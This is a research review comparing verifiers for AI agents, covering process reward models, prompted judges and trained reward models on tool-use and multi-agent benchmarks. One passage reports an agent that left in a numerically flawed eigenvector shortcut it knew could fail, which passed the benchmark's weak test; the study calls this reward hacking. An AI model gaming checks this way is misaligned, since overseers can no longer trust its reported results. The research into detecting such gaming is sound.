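| GPT-5 | Prompted judge | 87.3 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 83.7 | 74.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Prompted judge | 91.5 | 93.0 | 45.9 | 70.0 | 75.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Prompted judge | 90.1 | 86.7 | 40.8 | 75.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | Prompted judge | 74.6 | 80.1 | 35.2 | 62.1 | 63.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematical PRM | 29.7 | 69.4 | 36.9 | 67.0 | 50.8 |
| Llemma-7B-PRM | Mathematical PRM | 41.5 | 64.1 | 45.0 | 60.8 | 52.8 |
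| Math-Shepherd | Mathematical PRM | 59.3 | 33.6 | 53.0 | 57.7 | 50.9 |
| ToolPRM-GRPO | Tool-use PRM | 84.7 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 70.0 | 78.6 |

The mathematical models did not judge tool use reliably. Their average scores were close to chance, although their scores on individual sources were not. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 69 percent of pairs from ToolTalk but only 30 percent from GTA. With about 100 pairs from each, these results are unlikely to be due to chance. The model may have been responding to a feature of the text that accompanies correct actions in one source and wrong actions in the other. (Li and colleagues don't make clear whether this is the same model as Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which MAS-ProVe used.) The results are consistent with MAS-ProVe, where the process reward model lowered the average GAIA score.

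When the researchers used various models as verifiers to choose among eight candidates on GTA and BFCL, those that had scored below 50 percent on the benchmark often made the agents perform worse.

Training on tool use helped a great deal. Li and colleagues trained ToolPRM-GRPO, which has only 4 billion parameters, with reinforcement learning on other pairs from BFCL and ToolSandbox. It compares two actions and picks one, so it could equally count as a fine-tuned judge. Its lead over the three commercial judges comes entirely from BFCL. Without BFCL, it averages 76.0 percent, while they average 84 to 85.

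The BFCL results are also strange because GPT-5 and Claude Haiku did no better than guessing on test pairs whose labels they had helped to check. Many of these pairs may have gone to human reviewers because the models had disagreed, or the models' verdicts may have changed with the prompt.

An example from BFCL shows how ordinary knowledge can mislead a judge. A user wants to copy some files into a backup folder. A copy command normally accepts a path to a file in another folder, but in this simulated system it works only within the current folder, so the right action is to change folder first. Copying directly looks more efficient, and a judge can tell that it will fail only by reading the tool's description.

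### From claims to executed checks

A verifier with access to the agent's environment can look for evidence itself. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes one that inspects a computer after the agent has finished, chooses each check based on the last result, and can abstain. The system in *Veritas* (2026) instead writes a checking program from the task and the starting files, without seeing a reference solution.

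*Agent-as-a-Verifier* is more elaborate. It receives the task, the log of the agent's actions, the final answer and a copy of the files the agent left behind. Six language-model roles then work through these stages:

1. An extractor breaks the attempt into claims and records which claims depend on which. A claim about something that happened must point to a particular tool call in the log.
2. A compiler writes the checks that each claim must pass. For the final result, it sees only the task and information about the starting state, so the agent's own account can't lower the standard.
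3. A critic looks for a wrong result that would pass the checks and a right result that would fail them.
4. For each check, one role proposes a procedure (such as a test, a file inspection or a symbolic calculation), another runs it and a third audits the result.

An ordinary program combines the audited results into a verdict. From best to worst, the verdicts are verified, supported (the checks passed but some evidence is limited), partial (a check was impossible to run), unverified and refuted. Only conclusive evidence can refute a claim. A final result that rests on the log alone counts as unverified, however convincing the log is.

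On the catalogue question, the answer "Switzerland" would not get full approval under these rules, because nobody could check the flag. It might still rank first, because an answer that passes every possible check gets "partial", while a refusal to name a country fails the task's most obvious requirement and would probably get "refuted". The report on the answer would at least list the flag as something the system could not check.

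#### Results on 445 attempts

The main test uses attempts that Kwok and colleagues released for LLM-as-a-Verifier, with five attempts at each of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. The researchers replayed the recorded commands to reconstruct the final files. All five attempts passed on 50 tasks and none passed on three, so the choice of attempt mattered on only the remaining 36.

| Selector | Verifier model | All 89 tasks | 36 mixed tasks |
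|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, written grades | GPT-5.6 Luna | 74 | 24 |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, token probabilities | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 78 | about 28 |
| Agent-as-a-Verifier | GPT-5.6 Luna | 80 | 30 |
| Oracle | – | 86 | 36 |

With the same model, Agent-as-a-Verifier gained six tasks over LLM-as-a-Verifier. However, the researchers could not read GPT-5.6 Luna's token probabilities, so this version of LLM-as-a-Verifier lacked its main feature. The gain over the version with that feature is about two tasks.

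The scoring rule also favours the new system. A task counts as a success if any of the attempts tied for first place had passed, so a verifier that gave every attempt the same verdict would score 36 out of 36. The new system's five broad verdicts tie more easily than a continuous score. The study describes two tie-breaking rules, one based on violations of optional requirements and the other on the share of required checks that passed, but it doesn't report how many ties remained. Some of the 30 successes might disappear if the system had to pick one attempt.

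The new system is also far slower. It takes tens of minutes per attempt, while LLM-as-a-Verifier makes about five comparisons per task, each taking a few seconds.

The six failures show where running checks falls short. In two tasks, the verifier approved a bad result because it had compared the agent's work with data the agent itself had produced. In another two, it rejected the only good attempt because it read the instructions too literally. One of these tasks listed three libraries the program could use, and the verifier objected to a fourth, which is part of Python's standard library. In the remaining two, it could not run the decisive checks. A stronger verifier model corrected some errors in finding and interpreting evidence, but it repeated the circular comparison and the objection to the library.

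#### When the benchmark is wrong

In one case the verifier correctly judged a program that the benchmark's own tests misjudged. The task was to write a fast program that finds the largest eigenvalue λ of a matrix A and a matching eigenvector v, so that Av = λv. For 2 × 2 matrices, the agent used a shortcut that computes λ − a, where a is the top-left entry of A. When a is enormous and λ is almost equal to it, rounding makes this difference exactly zero, and the program returns a wrong eigenvector.

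The verifier found such a matrix after trying 4,083. The benchmark had checked only one random matrix of each size and gave the program full marks. The study calls this reward hacking. It could be a bug, but the agent had seen a similar failure in its own stress test and had left the shortcut in.

#### Checking while the agent works

The researchers also let the verifier send objections to an agent while it worked. The same GPT-5.6 Luna agent attempted each task once with these objections and once without them.

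| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved alone | Solved with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (public problems) | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 |
| CyberGym (software vulnerabilities) | 50 | 37 | 45 |

On one FrontierMath problem, the agent's first answer was wrong by about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for ordinary numerical checks to detect. The verifier refuted it with an analytic argument, and the agent then found the exact value.

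Across the three benchmarks, the agent solved 30 tasks only with the verifier and nine only without it, so the gain is unlikely to be luck. But the verifier made attempts take about ten times as long, and on two of the benchmarks the system sent the agent back to work up to three times if it tried to stop without approval. The study doesn't compare this setup with an agent that simply gets more time and more attempts, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the checks.

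### How much less is known than in mathematics

The evidence about verifiers is weaker for tool use than for mathematics. Researchers have tested many trained process reward models on human-labelled mathematical steps. The tool-use benchmark with the best human labels has no results for trained process reward models, and the benchmark that has such results relies largely on labels from language models. Commercial judges score higher than most open ones in both fields. Scores in the two fields aren't directly comparable because *ProcessBench* and *AgentProcessBench* calculate them differently.

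Mathematics also has better ways to settle a disagreement. Lean can check a formal proof, and an AIME answer is either right or wrong. Running a program is the nearest equivalent for command-line tasks, and it can expose mistakes in the official tests, as it did with the eigenvector program. Web research has no such check, since pages change and sites block access. Agent-as-a-Verifier ran its checks on Terminal-Bench with the network switched off, so its results there are weak evidence about questions like the one on the library catalogue.

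Nobody has yet used a verifier of this kind to choose among a team's messages on GAIA. The closest work is *DoVer* (Ma et al., 2026), which starts from failed multi-agent attempts at tasks from GAIA and a similar benchmark. The system hypothesizes what went wrong, changes the trajectory accordingly and checks whether the result improves. This turned 18 to 28 percent of the failures into successes, though a plain rerun might have produced some of them. It confirmed or refuted 30 to 60 percent of the hypotheses, so even direct intervention often failed to establish what had gone wrong.

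## Why the prompted judge came out ahead

Venkataramani and colleagues expected the judge to win, and they gave their reasons before presenting the results. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Reward models learn from the work of single solvers, so a team's messages are unfamiliar to them.
2. General-purpose language models cope better with unfamiliar input than specialised scorers do.
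3. Prompted judges should therefore be better at verifying teams.

The judge scored highest in 24 of 36 settings, which the researchers took as support for the argument. But the judge, GPT-5-mini, is also much more capable than either reward model, which alone could explain the result. The researchers also suggest that reasoning in words guides a team better than a "rigid" number does. This claim about the verifier's output needs separate evidence, because developers can also train a reward model on teams' messages or fine-tune a judge on a narrow set of tasks.

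### Weak and strong judges

MAS-ProVe's scores help separate the effect of a verifier's type from the effect of its strength. Three judges and both reward models chose after every agent call, on the same six systems and three benchmarks. The table gives each judge's lead over the reward models in percentage points, averaged across the 18 combinations of system and benchmark.

| Judge | Lead over the reward model | Lead over the process reward model |
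|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.1 | 5.9 |
| FARE-20B | 3.8 | 6.6 |

Run-to-run noise gives each of these leads a standard error of about one point. GPT-4o-mini's lead over the reward model could therefore easily be luck, while the leads of the two stronger judges are too large for that. (FARE-20B's score for ADAS on AIME 2024 is identical to the process reward model's, down to the standard deviation, so one of the two may be a copying error.)

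The judge's leads over the two reward models need different explanations. Replacing a strong judge with a weak one removes about three fifths of the lead over the preference-trained reward model, which suggests that the judge's ability accounts for most of that lead. But even the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, clearly beat the process reward model, so that model must have done poorly for some other reason.

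### Was the input too unfamiliar?

If the process reward model scored lower than the judge because its input was unfamiliar, the gap should have been smallest on mathematics, which it was trained on. In the main experiment, it trailed the GPT-5-mini judge by 5.6 points on AIME 2024, 5.7 on AIME 2025 and 5.4 on GAIA. But scores on GAIA are much lower overall, so the gap is proportionally larger there, and the comparison doesn't rule out unfamiliar input as the explanation.

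Debate provides another test of the first premise. Each message in a debate is one agent's step-by-step solution to the whole problem, much like the solutions in the process reward model's training data. Yet the process reward model lowered Debate's score and raised MaAS's in all six settings. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the first premise, though baseline scores that were high or low by chance could explain some of the contrast.

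The layout of the input may have mattered more than its content. MAS-ProVe's code stores a team's history as JSON, a standard data format, with entries named step_1, step_2 and so on. JSON replaces every line break inside an entry with a two-character code. The developers of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B split their training solutions into steps at blank lines, and those boundaries disappear if the history reaches the model as JSON. A general-purpose language model has been trained on plenty of JSON, so the format would hardly affect it. If this was the problem, a few lines of code could fix it.

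Input length is a less likely explanation. MaAS had the longest records, but they averaged only about 3,000 tokens per question, not counting the rereading at each checkpoint, so a scorer limited to 4,096 tokens could usually have read all of a record. The other four systems with token counts had much shorter records. The process reward model also helped MaAS more reliably than any other system. A few very long records could still have exceeded a limit, especially on GAIA.

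### A process reward model trained on a team

Yazdani and colleagues had already trained a verifier on multi-agent trajectories, MASPRM, in 2025, although Venkataramani and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had done so. The agents in its system act in a fixed order, and each has access only to the messages it has sent or received, while the scorer has access to the whole record up to that point.

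One example is a word problem about a fundraiser that sold 48 tickets for $2,230, with standard tickets at $35 and VIP tickets at $60. The question is how much more revenue came from VIP tickets than from standard ones. One agent extracts the facts, a second plans the equations, a third solves them and a fourth checks the answer. There were 22 VIP tickets and 26 standard ones, so the difference is $1,320 − $910 = $410. In a second run, the team finds the same ticket counts but calculates how much more the VIP tickets brought in than they would have at the standard price, which is 22 × $25 = $550. The algebra is correct, but the team set out to find the wrong quantity.

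MASPRM learns to spot such mistakes without any human labels on individual messages:

1. For each training question, a program builds a tree of possible conversations, with up to three alternative messages at each agent's turn, and runs 40 simulations through it.
2. Each simulation ends with an answer, which earns +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.
3. The program passes this reward back to every message on the path. A message's value is the average reward of the simulations that went through it. If eight simulations used one plan and six of them ended correctly, the plan's value is (6 − 2) / 8 = 0.5.
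4. The program pairs up siblings, which are alternative messages by the same agent at the same point in the same conversation, and marks the one with the higher value as preferred.
5. The scorer trains on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.

At each turn, the search follows the message with the highest value of

Q + c √(ln(1 + M) / (1 + N))

Here Q is the message's average reward so far, N is the number of simulations that have used it, M is the sum of N over the message and its siblings, and c is a constant, set to 4 for training. The second term is large for messages that the search has rarely tried, so an unlucky first simulation doesn't rule a message out. The program keeps at most eight pairs per question, or up to 56,800 for the 7,100 training questions from GSM8K.

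Pairing siblings avoids a weakness of ordinary Monte Carlo labels, which give valid steps low scores when a problem is hard. Two siblings share the same problem and history, so the difficulty affects both equally, and comparing them isolates the difference between the messages.

#### What the trained scorer added

Yazdani and colleagues tested MASPRM on GSM8K, MATH, the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU and the reading and logic test LogiQA. All the agents ran on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. MASPRM and the outcome reward model in the table each have 7 billion parameters, and both learned from the same team's records.

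| How the team ran | Scorer | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once | None | 47.2 | 31.0 | 48.4 | 32.5 |
| Five times, majority vote | None | 63.4 | 42.4 | 52.7 | 35.4 |
| Five times, weighted vote | Outcome | 66.6 | 47.8 | 63.1 | 41.6 |
| Five times, weighted vote | MASPRM | 67.8 | 49.2 | 67.2 | 43.0 |
| Best of five messages at every turn | MASPRM | 73.4 | 50.4 | 72.4 | 44.1 |
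| Tree search | Outcome | 68.4 | 46.2 | 67.1 | 41.4 |
| Tree search | MASPRM | 82.9 | 51.8 | 75.2 | 45.5 |

Under tree search, MASPRM beat the outcome model by 4.1 to 14.5 points. With 1.5-billion-parameter versions of both scorers, the margin was 2.0 to 3.0 points. When the small scorers only weighted the votes of finished runs, the outcome model matched MASPRM or beat it by up to 1.2 points.

This comparison provides little evidence about the first premise, because the outcome model was also trained on multi-agent records. It does show that scores for unfinished work are useful when the search can act on them.

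The row for the best of five messages at every turn is more relevant to MAS-ProVe because it tests nearly the same greedy loop, with five candidates instead of three. The loop beat a majority vote over five runs by 8.0 to 19.7 points while using exactly as many agent calls, a comparison that MAS-ProVe lacks. A process reward model can therefore guide a team of agents well, even without backtracking.

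Part of the reason is surely that a 7-billion-parameter scorer was checking the work of much smaller agents. With the 1.5-billion-parameter scorer, the greedy loop only matched the majority vote on GSM8K and MATH. In MAS-ProVe, a 7-billion-parameter scorer ranked the work of GPT-5-mini, so the scorer was less capable than the model it was judging.

#### How much unfamiliar input costs

Yazdani and colleagues also tested MASPRM on questions it hadn't been trained on. They transferred the 7-billion-parameter scorer between the two mathematics tests and between MMLU and LogiQA. Each dataset has its own team of agents, so each transfer changed the agents as well as the questions.

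| Test | Trained on the same test | Trained on the related test | Outcome model trained on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.9 | 73.6 | 68.4 |
| MATH | 51.8 | 47.9 | 46.2 |
| MMLU | 75.2 | 69.1 | 67.1 |
| LogiQA | 45.5 | 41.8 | 41.4 |

Scores were 3.7 to 9.3 points lower on the unfamiliar questions. This is the best direct evidence for the first premise, although MASPRM still beat the outcome model each time. MASPRM also kept its lead when the researchers replaced the agents with Llama 3.2 3B, a model from a different developer, without retraining the scorer.

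MASPRM scored 2.2 to 5.5 points higher with the team's full history than with only what the current agent could see. In MAS-ProVe, by contrast, the judge usually did better on AIME without the history. MASPRM may have learned in training which earlier messages matter, while a prompted judge has to infer this for every question.

A trained scorer is also much faster than a model that generates text. On GSM8K, one call to MASPRM took 0.16 seconds, while an agent took 18.94 seconds to write a message.

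Yazdani and colleagues didn't compare MASPRM with a prompted judge or with a process reward model trained on single solvers, and they didn't use AIME, so we can't tell how much of its success comes from training on multi-agent records in particular.

### A trained reward model against a judge

*MAS-Loop* (October 2026) includes judges. One model designs a team for each question, and a second reads the record of what happened and edits the design. Both versions of the team attempt the question. The researchers used the results to train a preference reward model, MAS-JudgeRM.

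The training data for MAS-JudgeRM came from 10,000 HotpotQA questions, narrowed to the 2,063 on which one version had clearly done better over repeated runs. Removing ties, duplicates and individual runs that went against the overall result left 8,223 pairs. MAS-JudgeRM is an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, further trained on these pairs. MAS-ProVe's reward model belongs to the same series.

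In the test, each verifier chose among the same 16 candidate teams for every question. Some verifiers saw only the design of each team, meaning its roles, tools and connections. Others also saw the record of its work. The reported percentages correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

| Verifier | Input | HotpotQA (of 200) | BrowseComp-Plus (of 168) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 106 | 13 |
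| Majority vote | Answers | 111 | 20 |
| Kimi-K3, judge | Design | 106 | 24 |
| Qwen3.8, judge | Design | 116 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judge | Design | 103 | 25 |
| Skywork reward model | Design | 110 | 18 |
| MAS-JudgeRM | Design | 115 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judge | Design and record | 120 | 35 |
| MAS-JudgeRM | Design and record | 120 | 38 |
| Oracle | – | 154 | 45 |

With the record, the trained reward model, MAS-JudgeRM, and the much larger judge both scored 60.00 percent on HotpotQA, each capturing 29 percent of the available gain. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions that MAS-JudgeRM never trained on, it scored 22.62 percent and the judge 20.83 percent, capturing 78 and 69 percent of the gain. That lead is only three questions. Even if the two verifiers had differed on just those three, one of two equally good verifiers would get all three right and the other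 none a quarter of the time.

A tie still weakens the conclusion that judges are better suited to teams, because a small model that only returns a number did as well as a large one that reasons in words. The second premise has better support in the design-only rows. All three judges beat every reward model on the unfamiliar BrowseComp-Plus questions, but on HotpotQA two of the three judges gave no improvement over using no verifier.

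Whether a verifier had the record mattered more than its type. With the record, MAS-JudgeRM's correct answers on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 19 to 38 and DeepSeek's from 25 to 35, but this took about four times as many tokens. The researchers didn't give the record to the ordinary Skywork model, so it's unclear how much of MAS-JudgeRM's performance comes from its training and how much from its better input. The test also has no mathematics, and the verifiers picked among complete runs, which is easier than ranking unfinished messages.

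#### Scoring the plan before the work

*Reward Modeling for Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Tsang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead introduces OrchRM, a reward model that scores the plan for assigning work to the agents, so it can compare plans before any agent has run. The researchers build pairs of better and worse plans from the intermediate output of earlier runs, without human labels, and train OrchRM on them with the Bradley–Terry loss. Six of the eight researchers also worked on MAS-ProVe.

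Tsang and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 8 percent when OrchRM is used to choose among candidates, on tasks that include mathematics, and up to ten times fewer tokens when it is used to train the planner. In *MAS-Loop*, however, OrchRM did only about as well as the ordinary Skywork model, getting 111 HotpotQA questions and 17 BrowseComp-Plus questions right, compared with 110 and 18 for Skywork. Those tasks may not suit OrchRM, but a plan also contains little evidence of how the work will turn out, and MAS-JudgeRM struggled too when it was given only designs.

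### The same reward models without a team

The first premise can also be tested on a single solver's work. If the reward models lost because the records came from multiple agents, they should do about as well as judges here. *AgentV-RL* (April 2026) includes both of MAS-ProVe's reward models in such a test. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 128 solutions to each problem, and each verifier chose from the same pool. The table gives the number of AIME 2024 questions answered correctly, out of 30, and the percentage answered correctly on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

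| Verifier | Type | AIME, 32 candidates | AIME, 64 | AIME, 128 | MATH500, 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Judge | 9 | 8 | 10 | 51.0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Judge | 9 | 9 | 11 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | Reasoning judge | 10 | 8 | 11 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Reasoning judge | 12 | 9 | 11 | 72.4 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | Outcome | 9 | 10 | 11 | 53.8 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Outcome | 12 | 11 | 12 | 55.4 |
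| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Process | 13 | 13 | 14 | 70.2 |
| Agentic-Verifier-Qwen3-4B | Fine-tuned judge | 14 | 15 | 16 | 79.0 |

The process reward model that finished last in MAS-ProVe beat every untrained judge on AIME in this comparison, at every number of candidates. It led by only one to five questions out of 30, and on MATH500 the Qwen3-4B judge was slightly ahead. The model was clearly competent at the work it was trained for, and it may have lost that competence when judging a team. This fits the first premise, but a difference in solvers could also explain it, because a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions are easier to rank than GPT-5-mini's.

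The Skywork model scored about the same as the judges that don't reason at length, and far below the process reward model on MATH500. It was already weak at mathematics before anyone gave it a team's messages, probably because it was trained on preferences instead of correctness. The first premise therefore isn't needed to explain why it scored lower than GPT-5-mini.

#### Size or written reasoning?

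Size by itself made little difference in this test. The 70-billion-parameter outcome model scored only 1.6 points higher than the Skywork model on MATH500, and the 24-billion-parameter Mistral judge scored about the same as the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge. Reasoning at length made the difference among the judges. Qwen3-4B, which reasoned at length, beat Mistral by more than 20 points even though it was the smallest judge.

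Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was a poor judge of its own solutions on MATH500. Its first attempts were right about 47 percent of the time, and choosing among 128 attempts raised this to only 51 percent.

The instructions may have hurt every judge's performance. Each judge had instructions to grade one solution at a time, to avoid writing a fresh solution and to use the "Expected Answer", although the prompt didn't contain one. GPT-5-mini had much better conditions in MAS-ProVe, where it received three candidates side by side and could solve the problem first.

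The fine-tuned judge shows how much a better procedure can help a small model. It starts from Qwen3-4B and checks each solution twice, once from the premises to the conclusion and once backwards from the conclusion to what it depends on. In each pass it plans its checks, carries them out using up to three short Python programs, and gives a verdict. The score is the average probability it assigns to "True" across the two passes. This takes 8,349 tokens per solution instead of 2,560.

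It was trained on 15,000 worked examples and then, with reinforcement learning, on 50,000 more. All were in mathematics, but it also became better at judging other kinds of work. It judged 70.9 percent of solutions correctly on a programming benchmark, up from 57.1 for plain Qwen3-4B, and 66.0 percent on HotpotQA, up from 40.0. Some of the gain must come from its tools, since it could run code on the programming benchmark and search the web on HotpotQA. But narrow training evidently doesn't have to make a verifier worse at unfamiliar tasks, though the second premise might suggest that it does.

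### How the judge's setup helped

GPT-5-mini had several other advantages in MAS-ProVe that were unrelated to training data. One was that it saw the candidates side by side, whereas a reward model scores each candidate alone and so can't use disagreements between them. If one candidate counts subsets differently from the other two, the judge can check that step for an error.

The judge could also solve the problem itself, so it was partly an extra solver. Suppose that three agents and the judge each have a 30 percent chance of answering a question correctly, and that the judge keeps a candidate that agrees with its own answer, or a random one if none does. If wrong answers never coincide, this raises the team's accuracy from 30 to 41 percent. A majority vote could also use the extra attempt, so this kind of gain doesn't show skill at verification.

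The same rule can lower the team's accuracy if the judge tends to make the same mistake as the agents. When all wrong answers are identical, accuracy falls from 30 to 22 percent, because the judge usually arrives at the common wrong answer and picks a candidate that shares it. On an easier question, where the judge and each agent have a 70 percent chance of being right, the rule raises accuracy from 70 to 78 percent, even though wrong answers are still identical.

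GPT-5-mini was judging its own work. Venkataramani and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias and cite earlier research in which language models favoured their own reasoning. A preference for its own style would have done little harm here, because GPT-5-mini had written all three candidates. The greater danger is that it could miss the same errors as a judge that it made as a solver. However, the paper also cites a study in which better solvers were better judges when one model did both jobs.

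The other two judges suggest that neither advantage is essential. FARE-20B did well even though it comes from a different model, and GPT-4o-mini helped the teams on AIME even though it can solve few of the problems. But GPT-4o-mini's lead over the reward model was small, so being able to solve the problems may well be what makes a judge's lead clear.

### The trouble with step scores

The process reward model may also have done poorly because it scores individual steps. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of verifier under the same conditions. Two return only a number, and two write an explanation first. In each pair, one judges the whole solution and the other judges every step. The verifiers in each comparison start from the same base models, so differences in size can't explain the result.

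In mathematics, with human step labels, the process model as usual beat the outcome model among verifiers that return only a number. Verifiers did better when they wrote out their assessments. The researchers then trained and tested the verifiers on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions from 14 fields, including law and medicine. On these questions, the two number-only models performed about equally. The verifier that wrote an explanation and judged the whole solution was best overall, with gains in every field, but the one that wrote a verdict on every step wasn't competitive.

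MAS-ProVe's judge writes an explanation and then ranks each candidate as a whole, a format similar to the one that did best in Lee and colleagues' tests across 14 fields. Those tests included no multi-agent records, which supports the idea that the form of a verifier's output matters apart from any effect of unfamiliar input. However, Lee and colleagues averaged ten written checks for each solution in these fields, so the verifiers that wrote checks used far more computing than the others.

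#### Long solutions and noisy labels

Lee and colleagues give two reasons why step scoring failed. First, a verifier's small errors add up over many steps, just as a solver's do. If a verifier wrongly rejects 2 percent of valid steps, and one rejected step is enough to reject a solution, it will reject about a third of correct 20-step solutions. Second, a verifier that stops at the first mistake can't reward a solver for correcting it.

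Both problems should be worse with teams of agents, because their records are long and the agents often repair one another's errors. A repaired error stays in the record, so the lowest step score stays low.

A shared history can also hide the differences between candidates. Suppose the worst earlier step scores 0.30, and three candidates for the next message score 0.90, 0.60 and 0.40. If the program takes the minimum over the whole record, all three get 0.30 and the choice is arbitrary. The product or the last score would keep them in the right order. The minimum is one of the two rules that suit this model, but it is safer with separate solutions, which have no steps in common.

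The second cause is noise in the labels. Step labels from experts are too expensive to collect in 14 fields, so a 70-billion-parameter Llama model supplied them, and it made mistakes. Training data for the written verifiers also goes through a filter that keeps an example only if its verdicts match the labels. For the step-by-step version, every step has to match. If each step matches 95 percent of the time, the filter keeps 77 percent of five-step solutions but only 36 percent of 20-step ones. The verifier then trains mostly on short solutions, with few long ones to prepare it for those in the test. Lee and colleagues found this kind of shift in solution length in their own data and consider it a main reason for the failure.

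Label noise is a less convincing explanation for why MAS-ProVe's process reward model did worse than the judge, because the model's developers kept only solutions on which two sources of labels agreed. That filter may also have favoured short solutions. MASPRM shows that step scores can work for teams when the training pairs come from the team itself, but its teams took only three or four turns per question, while MAS-Zero averages almost 22 steps.

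### Which premises survive

The first premise holds in a weaker form. Unfamiliar input lowers a trained scorer's performance by several points, as MASPRM's transfer results show, and it probably contributed to the process reward model's collapse in MAS-ProVe. It explains much less of the preference-trained reward model's poor performance, since that model was already weak on mathematics from a single solver.

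The second premise holds mainly for strong general-purpose models and those that reason at length. In *AgentV-RL*, small judges that answered quickly helped little even on familiar mathematics, and a specialised verifier trained only on mathematics improved on code and research questions.

GPT-5-mini beat the two reward models it faced, but this doesn't show that prompted judges are better than reward models in general. MAS-JudgeRM matched a large judge once it had been trained on multi-agent records and received them as input. A cleaner test, which nobody has yet published, would use the same base model as a prompted judge, an ordinary reward model and a reward model trained on multi-agent records, and have each choose among the same teams' messages on AIME.
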